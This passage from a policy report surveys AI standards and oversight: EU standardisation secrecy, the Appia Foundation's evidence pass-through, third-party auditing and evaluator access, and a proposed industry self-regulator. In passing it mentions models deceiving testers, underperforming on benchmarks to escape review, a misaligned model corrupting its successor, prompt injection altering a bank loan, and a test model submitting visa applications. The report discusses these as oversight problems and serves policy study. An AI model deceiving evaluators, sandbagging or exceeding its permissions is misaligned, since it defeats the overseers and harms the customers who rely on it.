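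JTC 21's draft risk-management standard does not specify what level of risk is acceptable, so the committee has largely left that political question to the companies that sell the systems. Engineers therefore do not have to rule on discrimination, but a job applicant may be no better off if the vendor decides.

The complaint about secrecy is well founded. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, asked the Commission for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and for the agendas and minutes of one working group. The Commission replied that it did not hold them. The committee's online platform requires a login and shows only which national body appointed each expert. A consultant could therefore draft a clause for a client without the public learning who the client was. The Commission also told the Ombudsman that it must refuse access to preparatory documents because disclosure would harm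 the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

Corporate Europe Observatory also claims that large technology companies dominate the committee. The Commission cites a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of JTC 21. This is some evidence against the claim, but "independent" experts may have corporate clients, and outsiders cannot check the answers. Other groups do have influence, because Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, leads the working group on risk and quality management, and consumer experts sit in every working group. The EU gives the four official stakeholder organisations a total of about €4.2 million a year for standards work on all subjects.

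The paywall now matters less for finished standards. In the *Public.Resource.Org* case of 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The Commission accepts that it must disclose such standards, which should include EN 18286 since its citation in October. But DIN charges at least €173.40 for the risk-management draft, and charged at least €149.80 for the draft of EN 18286. The public's right of access therefore begins only after the stage when comments could most easily change the text.

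The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) closed the campaigners' complaint on 25 November. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found no maladministration and judged that the Commission meaningfully reviews the standards' substance before approving them. She also encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more transparency. Her finding does not establish that the secrecy is necessary. Her inquiry concerned an EU institution, while CEN and CENELEC are private organisations that set their own rules. In April, she had noted that the Court had not decided whether the public interest also extends to minutes and lists of participants.

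Defenders of the system reply that regulators lack the technical staff to write such rules themselves. The Commission argues that the work needs industry expertise, and that applying its usual conflict-of-interest rules would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider. The Commission's staffing gives the defenders some support, since only seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as registered observers, two of them less actively.

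But the Commission has shown that it can at least judge the draft standards. In February 2025, about a dozen of its officials reviewed every draft and found problems with the level of detail, the scope and how the standards fitted together. The Commission concluded that it had enough expertise to carry out the final reviews without outside consultants. The shortage of staff also does not justify hiding affiliations, since an engineer from Microsoft can contribute just as much when her employer is disclosed.

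The Code of Practice is the best evidence that a public body can get technical help without handing the procedure to a private organisation. Independent experts wrote it in about nine months, published drafts and made the final text free to read. It is less detailed than a full set of technical standards, and companies lobbied over it too, so it does not prove that the Commission could have replaced JTC 21.

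The AI Act also lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" where harmonised standards are missing or inadequate. The Ada Lovelace Institute recommends using them for safety and fundamental rights concerns that the standards do not cover, and suggests that a benchmarking institute take up questions JTC 21 avoids. In February 2026, the Commission had no plans to write any but said it would reconsider if the finished standards proved unsatisfactory. The risk-management standard would be a sensible place to start, because the Commission could set the limits on acceptable harm itself and leave the engineering to JTC 21.

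## The Appia Foundation and independent auditors: checking that a standard is met

An auditor who checks a company against the EU's quality-management standard, or against a framework written for SB 53, has to interpret words such as "appropriate" and "proportionate". Two competent auditors could interpret them differently and reach opposite conclusions about the same model. The Appia Foundation, which the Linux Foundation launched in June 2026, plans to turn general standards into detailed criteria that an assessor can apply.

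### Thirteen companies and two layers of specifications

The Linux Foundation's announcement (2026) names 13 initial members, which do not include Anthropic. Most, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Arm, Mastercard, Ericsson and Siemens, build AI or use it in their products. Three others make money from checking or insuring AI: Nemko tests and certifies products, Naaia sells compliance software, and Armilla sells insurance.

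The specifications have two layers. According to *Google, Microsoft offer specs to help you prove your AI is behaving*, the Requirements and Guidance layer will help users work out what they have to do, and the Assessment Enablement layer will cover how to evaluate it. For example, the requirements layer might require testing a bank's chatbot for false statements about interest rates. The assessment layer might specify how many questions to ask, who grades the answers and how to report grading errors.

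Appia stresses that these documents are not standards, which come from recognised bodies such as ISO and IEC. In the EU, meeting an Appia specification therefore gives no presumption of conformity. The distinction matters much less to a supplier whose largest customer requires the specification by contract.

At its launch, Appia had published a white paper but no finished specifications. Members write the specifications in working groups, and Nemko Digital advertised early membership as a chance to shape the criteria "while they are still taking form". So companies that expect to be assessed will write the criteria together with companies that expect to sell the assessments. Both groups want assessments to be cheap and widely accepted, and neither has an obvious reason to want many failures. Appia has promised to make the specifications public, so outsiders will at least be able to point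 out weak ones.

### A model, a fine-tuned copy and a bank

Appia's most useful idea is "evidence pass-through". A company that builds on somebody else's component would reuse the evidence that the component meets the relevant specification and assess only its own part. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* gives this reuse as a reason OpenAI helped to found Appia, because different organisations often develop the model, the infrastructure and the application.

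Suppose a developer trains a general-purpose model and has it assessed. A smaller company then fine-tunes the model, training it further on 20,000 conversations about loans. A bank buys the result, connects it to customers' accounts and lets it change repayment dates. The bank receives the developer's file of evidence and has to decide how much of it still applies.

| Evidence from the developer | Does it still hold for the bank? | What the bank also needs |
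|---|---|---|
| An ISO/IEC 42001 audit of the developer | Yes, for the developer's own work | Evidence of how the fine-tuning company manages its work |
| Records of the original training data | Yes, but they are incomplete | Records of the 20,000 added conversations |
| The hash of the original model file | Yes, as proof of which model the company started from | A hash of the fine-tuned model |
| A test that found 8 harmful answers per 1,000 prompts | No | The same test on the fine-tuned model |
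| A test for dangerous biological knowledge | Partly. Loan conversations won't teach the model biology, but they may weaken its refusals | A new test of the refusals |
| A test of the developer's output filter | Only if the bank's traffic still goes through that filter | A test of whatever filter the bank uses |

The developer's harmful-answer test does not apply to the fine-tuned model because the developer ran it before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning changes the numbers a model uses to compute its answers, and it can make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests even when all the new examples are harmless. If the fine-tuned model gives 30 harmful answers per 1,000 prompts, a bank that relies on the developer's figure of 8 will underestimate the rate almost fourfold.

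Neither supplier's evidence covers the bank's decision to let the chatbot change repayment dates. A prompt injection that would have produced only a strange answer in the developer's tests could now alter a customer's loan, so the bank has to assess that permission itself.

Reuse can still save a lot of work. Suppose 20 companies each fine-tune the same model and sell the result to 10 different banks. If each of the 200 banks assessed the original model, the fine-tuned model and its own product, they would carry out 600 assessments. With reuse, 221 would be enough: one of the original model, 20 of the fine-tuned models and 200 of the banks' products. The drawback is that a careless assessment of the original model would mislead all 200 banks.

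The fine-tuning company also has a reason to describe its changes as minor, because it would then avoid the new tests. A specification could prevent this by making the behavioural test results lapse whenever the model file's hash changes. However, only customers who hold the file can check the hash. A bank that uses the model over the internet has to trust the supplier to announce changes, or monitor the model for them itself.

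In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a more general rule, under which every audit finding would list the assumptions it depends on and lapse automatically once one of them stopped being true. They warn that a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep adjusting models and the software around them. Appia's pass-through needs a rule of this kind, or evidence will keep being passed down the supply chain after it has expired.

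### Three other routes to an outside check

Appia plans to write criteria and leave the assessments to others. Three other schemes focus on the assessors and on what a company gains or loses from the result.

| Route | Who pays | What the checker may see | What follows from a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI auditing | Usually the developer, though Brundage and colleagues want alternatives | Depending on the level, the model's internals, training, computing budget, governance records and staff | A critical report to the board and executives, and sometimes to a regulator |
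| AIUC-1 | The company that wants its AI agent certified and insured | The agent and the controls around it, but not normally how another company trained the underlying model | No certificate, and probably costlier insurance or none |
| Verification organisations | Usually the developer that seeks verification | Whatever the organisation's state-approved plan requires | No verification, and none of the legal benefits attached to it |

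**Frontier AI auditing.** Miles Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine a whole AI company, including models that only its staff use, and to use non-public information to verify its safety claims. Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, leads AVERI, an organisation launched in January 2026 to promote such audits.

The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. Level 1 matches the best current practice, and the paper recommends it for frontier AI in general. At Level 2, auditors get more access and rely less on the company's statements. The paper recommends this level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At Level 4, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, so audits can't currently rule out such deception, even at an honest company.

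To protect trade secrets, a few members of the audit team might read certain documents on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system might summarise material too sensitive to share even in this way. The auditor would then depend on the summary's accuracy, and if the company's own model wrote it, that model might be the one under audit.

This scheme has no automatic penalty for failing an audit. The paper's remedy is to give developers a reason to be audited, for instance by requiring an audit from companies that sell AI to the government. A developer that doesn't want government contracts would have less reason to get one.

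**AIUC-1 and insurance.** AIUC-1 is the AI Underwriting Company's standard for AI agents. The company combines certification with insurance. A supplier has its agent tested and audited against requirements in areas such as security, reliability and data protection, and the results help an insurer decide whether to cover the agent. Two of the company's staff helped write *Frontier AI Auditing*.

An insurer that may have to pay for a certified agent's unauthorised refunds has a reason to care whether the audit was good. It also wants evidence of a kind that most benchmarks don't provide. Armilla argues that estimates of the probability and severity of a loss have to come from evidence about how the system behaves in use, not from benchmark scores or governance policies.

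There is plenty of that evidence for refunds but little for catastrophes. Policies also limit how much the insurer pays. If the limit is $50 million, the insurer loses the same amount whether an accident causes $50 million or $5 billion of damage, so it has no financial reason to prevent damage above the limit. Insurance is therefore a promising way to check for data leaks and unauthorised actions by agents, but a poor one for biological weapons. The AI Underwriting Company also has a conflict of interest, because a standard that few agents could meet would leave it with few customers.

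**Independent verification organisations.** California's 2026 law on independent verification organisations builds on an older idea, in which the state approves private bodies and each company chooses one to check it. SB 813, a 2025 state senate bill, would have had the attorney general approve each body based on its plan for auditing developers and reducing risks. A developer with a certificate could have used it as a defence in some lawsuits over injury or property damage.

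A legal defence is a much stronger reward than a badge on a website, so more developers would probably volunteer. But a lax check would also do more harm, because an injured person could lose a case because of it. The state would need officials who can recognise a bad audit, and it would have to be willing to withdraw its approval from a body that certified too easily. A body that checks many developers would also be hard to close, since closing it would cast doubt on all its certificates at once.

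### What evaluators have been able to see

Outside checks of frontier models are still uncommon. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards, the reports that developers publish with their models. Of 519 evaluations, 68% were internal. The rest came from a small group of outside evaluators who appear repeatedly across developers.

Those evaluators often lack the access they need to test a model thoroughly. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported in July that they often share a single connection to the model with other testers. The connection limits how many requests they can make, so they run out before they can finish. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't specify what that means in practice.

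Testing only the finished model is a further weakness. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the evaluation company Apollo Research, argues that such tests could not have caught the July incident involving Hugging Face, because it arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model could also do damage inside the company before its release, for example by trying to corrupt its successor. Apollo Research wants evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. It is preparing to offer this service itself, but the argument about timing holds regardless of who does the evaluation.

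Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive "employee-like access". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members have company equipment and desks and can use internal tools. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and with the consulting firm Accenture.

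OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also pledged employee-level access in September. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but finds that the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge. Both companies are doing this voluntarily, and each decides how much access to give.

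Evaluators also need to keep their test prompts secret from developers, which AILuminate cannot do when it sends its prompts through a developer's interface. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which, according to three Google DeepMind researchers, "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The researchers expect this guarantee to matter most for cybersecurity tests and tests by governments. If it works at scale, developers will find it much harder to train on a test.

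### How companies responded to 179 findings

An outside check reduces a risk only if somebody acts on what it finds. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, is the most direct evidence on whether anyone does. It draws 1,120 separate findings about frontier models from 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026.

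They classified 211 of these as adverse, meaning that tests of an identifiable model or developer had revealed a possible hazard of a kind that developers class as serious in their own safety frameworks. They then looked for company responses to 179 findings that met preset criteria for significant risk. They counted a response if the company had publicly documented a specific and proportionate measure, such as a model change, a new safeguard or an access restriction, and had attributed it to the finding.

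The researchers found no such response to 154 of the 179 findings (86%). Governments did little to make up for this. The researchers documented some effect on policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action.

The true share of findings that led to a fix could be well above 14%, because the 86% counted as having no response would include flaws that a developer fixed quietly or fixed publicly without crediting the evaluator. OpenAI says that tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and its British counterpart led to improvements in its systems.

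But a bank choosing a model can't see the quiet fixes either. If an evaluator reports a jailbreak in May and the developer has announced nothing by August, the bank does not know whether the jailbreak still works. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor can withhold the certificate until the company acts, but evaluators of frontier models have usually had no similar power.

The Belfer Center compares this situation with the oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommends formal procedures for responding to findings, fixing problems and checking the fixes. A modest version would require the developer to respond to each serious finding by a deadline, either by describing its fix or by explaining why it disagreed or needed more time. The evaluator would then repeat the test. This would cost little compared with the evaluation and would remove most of the guesswork from the 86% figure.

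### Why access alone is not evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) argues that the leading companies have committed to letting evaluators see their operations, and the problem now is making the results useful. An evaluator with a desk and a company laptop may learn a great deal, but the public learns only what the evaluator can publish and support.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) illustrates the difference. METR had unusually deep access to internal information and freely published its highest-level conclusions. But Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that the details could help other AI developers move faster.

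METR had secured the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is far better than silent editing, because readers know what is missing. They still have to trust METR's judgement, though. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert with the same documents might have drawn a different conclusion.

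A second evaluator with equal access would partly solve the problem. If two teams read the same confidential files separately and agreed, an outsider would have more reason to believe them, even without seeing the files. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from September with more than 100 signatories, calls for several evaluation organisations at each company and for their freedom to explain where they disagree.

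Access is also of little use without a definite claim to check. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. There is also no settled method for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control. Cotra considers talk of "auditing" premature given the state of the science, and argues that evaluators and companies should publish their evidence so that other researchers can improve the methods.

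This objection is much weaker for claims about ordinary security, such as an agent's permissions, which auditors can already check. The auditing proposals would be easier to defend if they started with these claims and treated verdicts on alignment as provisional.

*Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) offers a simple check for any such claim, which is to compare what the company claims with what the testers tested. In the bank example, the salesperson might claim that the chatbot is safe for customers, based on a test of whether the original model gives harmful answers. That test involved a different model from the chatbot's, no customer accounts and no questions about loans, so it does not support the claim, however carefully the tester carried it out.

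To make this comparison, readers need to know what the testers did. OpenAI published guidance on outside evaluations, *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations*, in May 2026. According to the company's summary, assessments should disclose which system the testers used, what tools it had, how they tried to bring out its abilities, what resources they had, and how they checked the results. These requirements are sensible, and Appia's assessment layer would be a good place for them because OpenAI is already a member.

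### When the assessed company pays

Suppose an auditor earns $2 million a year from a developer and hopes to keep the contract for five years. A harsh report could lose the auditor up to $10 million in fees, while a lenient one loses it nothing unless somebody exposes the leniency later. This can sway even an honest auditor, because many findings require judgement and it is easy to give a good client the benefit of the doubt. Developers can also choose the auditor with the most lenient reputation.

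*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found that developers fund some of the outside evaluators that assess them. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter would allow a developer to pay for an evaluation only if AI companies do not own or govern the evaluator, they have no other significant business with it, and no payment depends on the findings.

The ban on payment for favourable findings is necessary, but a contract can comply by offering a flat fee whatever the result, and both sides will still know that a lenient auditor is more likely to be hired again. The ban on other business also matters, because a firm might accept a small loss on an honest audit but not the loss of a large consulting account.

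Anthropic's own conditions are similar. It wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company they assess and not to depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture probably meets this test because it is far too large to depend on Anthropic, but the two companies also have a commercial partnership. If that business is significant, Accenture might fail the Forum's stricter test. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's approach will produce any meaningful oversight.

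Brundage and colleagues propose further protections. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships and work under standard terms, so that a developer could not shop around for an easy audit. People moving between AI companies and auditors would have to observe a waiting period. A non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US body that supervises the accountants of listed companies, could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The government would approve the non-profit's standards.

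They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. One possibility is a common fund that every developer would pay into, and the fund's managers would choose the auditor and set the fee. This is a stronger remedy than disclosure because a developer could no longer reward a lenient auditor with another contract. However, the managers would need protection from the developers' influence.

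Evaluators that refuse the industry's money can still have conflicts of interest. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found that a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources supplies most of the visible funding, so an evaluator that offends one of them has few alternatives. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have also attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long funded AI safety work. Such ties do not show that a finding is wrong, but they give a developer an easy way to dismiss it, which is another reason to have several evaluators with different funders.

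A developer can also pressure an evaluator by ending its access. An evaluator whose reputation depends on access to a frontier company has a lot to lose from a report the company dislikes, even if a charity pays all its salaries. A fixed term of access that the developer cannot cut short would help, and a legal right of access would help more. According to MINT Research, such access is becoming a legal obligation, and AVERI endorsed the Illinois bill that became SB 315.

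## The Standards Authority for Frontier AI: a proposed self-regulator

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body that would certify outside auditors and set common rules for testing AI models, according to press reports from September 2026. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would be a self-regulatory organisation, which is funded by an industry and makes and enforces rules for its own members. Some of these organisations answer to a government agency. The companies first wanted this one to as well, but the reported plan has no government oversight.

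### How a federal plan became a private one

In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to give the government access to frontier models before wider release. *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) reports that compliance was voluntary and that an earlier draft had a much longer review window. By early July, officials were reportedly negotiating with companies over benchmarks, release timelines and who could use new models in the United States and abroad.

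The government had meanwhile begun to intervene without any agreed standard. In June, it imposed export controls that led Anthropic to temporarily disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. OpenAI made significant changes at the government's request before releasing its Sol model. Both companies considered these interventions out of proportion to the safety problems officials had found, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026).

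On 14 July, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, by Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis, called for a federally overseen standards body, funded mostly by industry, that would review frontier models for up to 30 days before release. Three days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan for a regulator that would have reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees US financial markets. The federal plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration.

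OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that the idea came from Hassabis's proposal, which is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates US brokerage firms.

OpenAI has confirmed nothing beyond that. The other details come from The Information's report of 24 September, which *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) summarises. The report's unnamed sources gave the body's tentative name and said it would have no government oversight and would launch in late 2026 or early 2027. Later reports added that the body would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying auditors. The companies do not appear to have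 published a charter, a budget or a list of members by early December.

In late September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI agreed to a White House accord on internal security controls, independent safety evaluations and board oversight. It encourages the companies to "meet regularly to establish standards and best practices". In his Council on Foreign Relations article *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer at the National Security Agency, expects the government to implicitly allow the six companies to form a self-regulatory body. The government has not announced any such permission.

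A new federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, adopted its charter on 15 October. It has 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting. The companies could therefore launch their self-regulator before the government has decided whether to supervise it.

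### How FINRA gets brokers to comply

Nearly every US brokerage firm that deals with the public must belong to FINRA. FINRA writes rules of conduct. The SEC publishes proposed changes to them for comment and approves most of the changes before they take effect. FINRA's examiners inspect firms and read their records.

If FINRA finds that a broker has traded a customer's savings back and forth just to earn commissions, it can fine the firm, order it to compensate the customer, or suspend or expel it. The firm can appeal to the SEC, but an expelled firm cannot stay in business by joining a rival association, because none exists. FINRA is a private organisation, but its power comes from the law and the SEC.

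| Feature | FINRA | Hassabis's July proposal | Reported plan for the Standards Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for nearly all firms that deal with the public | Voluntary at first. Later, a frontier model would have to pass the review to enter the US market | Lacks compulsion, because no law requires a developer to join |
| Approval of rules | The SEC approves most rules | Federal oversight, with no agency specified | Lacks government approval |
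| Examinations | FINRA's staff inspect members | The body tests models, with federal agencies and national laboratories helping on security | Would have testing standards and certified auditors. Undecided whether its own staff would inspect developers |
| Fines and expulsion | Both | No fines, but a failing model could eventually lose access to the US market | Undecided |
| Funding | Industry | Mostly industry | Not announced |
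| Board | More public governors than industry ones | Includes independent technical experts and open-source representatives | Not announced |

Compulsory membership is the most important difference, because FINRA's penalties depend on it. Suppose an AI developer could gain $200 million by hiding a failed test and releasing its model a month early. If the body would discover this half the time, the fine would have to exceed $400 million to deter the developer. But a voluntary member can resign instead of paying. If resigning would cost the developer only $50 million in lost customers, the fine would not deter it.

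The founders could partly solve this with contracts. When joining, each member could agree that it would still owe any fine after leaving, or deposit the money with a third party in advance. The companies could adopt such terms without waiting for Congress, so whether they do would be a good test of how serious they are.

### What a 30-day review would involve

Hassabis's proposal is the most detailed public account of how such a body might test models. A model would count as "Frontier-class" if it reached certain scores on benchmarks that the body chose and regularly updated. The EU and California instead use the amount of training computation. Benchmark scores reflect a model's abilities more closely than computation does, but computation is easier to verify from records, and a developer could escape review by making its model perform badly on the benchmarks.

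The review would cover cybersecurity, biological threats and other high-risk abilities. Tests of agents could look for deception and attempts to bypass safety guardrails. Hassabis also wants models to produce reasoning that people can read. The body would update its evaluations, perhaps every quarter, and would at first consult developers when doing so. It would eventually write its own tests and keep them secret from developers.

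Anthropic and OpenAI together release a flagship model every 19 days, so if each review took the full 30 days, one or two of their models would be under test at any time. A well-funded body could manage that. The 30-day limit is a bigger problem for biological risks, because laboratory trials are slow and reviewers would have to rely on quicker, less conclusive tests.

If a model deceived its testers on day 20, the developer could still release it on day 30 during Hassabis's voluntary phase. Once the review became mandatory, the developer could not deploy the model in the United States until it passed. Under the reported plan, the outcome would depend on powers that the companies have not specified. A review just before release would also miss earlier accidents, such as the Hugging Face incident.

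### The government already tests models by agreement

CAISI, part of the US Commerce Department, already runs voluntary tests of frontier models before release. In August 2024, its predecessor signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. OpenAI reported in 2025 that it had fixed, within one business day, two security flaws that CAISI had found in ChatGPT Agent. The flaws could have let an attacker take control of a user's session.

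CAISI cannot require such access. Companies give evaluators access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. The June order called for earlier access but did not require it.

The Standards Authority would do much of the same work as CAISI. CAISI has the advantage that it can work with classified information and does not depend on developers for money. An industry body could probably pay higher salaries and buy more computing power, and its members could agree to a common limit that CAISI has no power to impose.

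Two sets of tests could also produce conflicting results. Suppose CAISI finds that a model can break into a hospital's network, while an auditor certified by the Standards Authority, using weaker prompts, finds that it can't. The developer would prefer to publicise only the auditor's result. A rule that members must disclose both results would prevent this, unless the government classified CAISI's finding. It would be simpler to leave national security tests to CAISI and make its conclusions part of the common standard. Hassabis's proposal comes close to this, because the organisation he proposes would work with federal agencies on those tests.

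Incident reporting has the same overlap. The Super Intelligence Force has assigned Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, to build a system for developers to warn the government early of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The task force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. If the Standards Authority writes its own reporting rules, a developer might have to report the same incident in three formats, one each for the task force, the Authority and California. A shared form would save work and make the reports easier to compare.

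### Speed, expertise and one bar for competitors

A private body could change its tests as soon as its members agreed. The SEC, by contrast, can take up to 240 days after publishing a contested rule to decide on it. In that time, Anthropic and OpenAI would release about a dozen flagship models. Quarterly updates would be impossible if each needed this kind of approval. But the SEC, or another agency, could approve the procedure for choosing tests and leave the tests themselves to the body, so the need for speed doesn't justify having no oversight.

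A stronger argument is that few people can test frontier models in a scientifically valid way, and they increasingly work in the private sector. Hassabis argues that industry money would attract them and pay for large-scale testing.

Rivals would also face the same requirements, so a careful developer would lose much less by waiting. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported in July that the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all wanted outside testing before release. They disagreed about who should have the final word:

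- **Hassabis** wanted an industry-funded body under federal oversight, like FINRA.
- **Dario Amodei of Anthropic** wanted a federal agency that could block a model's release from the first day, as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft.
- **Sam Altman of OpenAI** wanted a US-led international forum that would certify countries and companies, like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

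The reported plan is weaker than all of these, because it drops the government role that even Hassabis's version included.

A common standard also works only for developers that accept it. On 17 July, the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, which rivals more expensive models from OpenAI and Anthropic. If Moonshot doesn't join, members still lose business whenever they delay a release and Moonshot doesn't. Hassabis proposes eventually applying the review to every frontier model sold in the United States, including foreign ones, but only a government can enforce that.

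Some supporters see distance from the government as an advantage. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues for independent standard-setting and auditing instead of a regulator under White House control. The June interventions give this argument some support, since companies could not tell in advance what would satisfy officials. But a good design would also need independence from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes a voluntary document from the White House and leading developers as a path towards self-regulation, but warns that it leaves questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

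### The charge of a cartel

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading US companies on 13 September of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agrees that AI needs guardrails but disputes who should write them, who may take part and whose interests they protect.

Cohere competes with these companies and would gain if their plan failed. It also came last in Stelling and colleagues' comparison of safety frameworks, so it has reason to fear a demanding standard. Gomez's concern is still reasonable, because large developers can afford certification much more easily than small ones. If a review cost $5 million, it would take 0.05% of annual revenue at a company that brings in $10 billion and 10% at one that brings in $50 million.

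Hassabis would address this by exempting models below the frontier, including those from start-ups and universities, and giving open-source developers seats on the board. The exemption would protect most small companies, but one that built a frontier model would lose it just as it became a serious competitor. Nguyen suggests adding other members, such as banks and healthcare companies that use frontier AI, government laboratories and public-interest groups. If the body rejected their advice, they could object publicly or appeal to a government overseer. That is a better safeguard than the exemption, but it needs the government role that the companies have reportedly given up.

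The lack of oversight also creates a legal problem. US antitrust law restricts agreements among competitors to delay products or shut out rivals. Courts have sometimes exempted financial self-regulation from antitrust law because the SEC supervises the conduct. A purely private body would have a much weaker claim to an exemption. Hassabis also suggested that his body could coordinate a slowdown among developers if necessary, a power that would be the hardest to defend without government backing.

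The founders could make membership valuable by persuading cloud companies and large customers to refuse models from non-members. The penalties would then matter, but Gomez's accusation would become much more convincing. If non-members lost nothing, the body would look less like a cartel but have little power over anyone.

The history of brokerage regulation also supports the critics. In 1996, the SEC censured the National Association of Securities Dealers, the self-regulator that preceded FINRA, for failing to police members who had cheated investors by coordinating the prices they quoted on Nasdaq. An outside agency had to correct the association, and no agency would have the same power over the Standards Authority.

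Tom Wheeler, in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, stresses that AI labs must make decisions in the public interest. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), goes further, proposing that the government examine each major developer from the outset. Accredited private verifiers might help later, but only the government would impose binding consequences. Developers could then not avoid a fine by resigning from a self-regulator, but the government would have to recruit the scarce experts whom Hassabis hopes to attract with industry money.

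### Five questions about the design

In July, Nguyen, Kat Duffy and Elham Tabassi, a former chief AI adviser at NIST, set out five problems that any FINRA-style body for AI would have to solve. They were responding to the federal version of the plan, but most of the problems are harder for a private body to solve.

| Question | Why it is difficult | Answers on offer |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Developers would pay the body that judges them | Fund the safety specifications only with non-industry money, and let developers pay for shared testing tools |
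| National security | Test results could be useful to an enemy, and the body would become a target for spies | Work with a national laboratory or a federally funded research centre |
| Legitimacy | Allies may distrust a US industry body, and the public also worries about jobs, privacy and inequality | Give public-interest groups a role and foreign institutes a forum |
| Access and talent | Developers decide what evaluators see, and few people can do the work | Make review a condition of entering the US market, and use industry money to recruit |
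| Measurement | Tests become too easy, results carry unreported uncertainty, and systems change after certification | Update the tests every quarter and keep some secret from developers |

The most original proposal is to protect the authority's independence by splitting its funding, so that developers pay for expensive equipment but not for the people who decide what "safe" means. The Council on Foreign Relations article compares industry funding to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies that issued bonds paid the agencies that rated them. It suggests that MLCommons or a similar engineering body could run the shared equipment. Splitting the funding is sensible, but the people who define safety would still need a neutral funder, and outside evaluators already depend on a small number of funders.

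A board with a majority of public members, like FINRA's, would also help. Critics worry that even FINRA's public members gradually acquire industry ties, so the Standards Authority would need rules on its public members' past and future employment too.

A private body would need a government partner on national security, because only the government can grant its staff security clearances. Nguyen suggests Sandia National Laboratories or Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. The partner could tell the body which dangers to test for without sharing all its secrets.

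The proposal is weakest on measurement. New and secret test questions make cheating harder, but they do not show how uncertain a result is or whether it still applies after the developer changes the model. The authority could at least require every report to give a margin of error and an expiry date.

### A stock exchange's alternative

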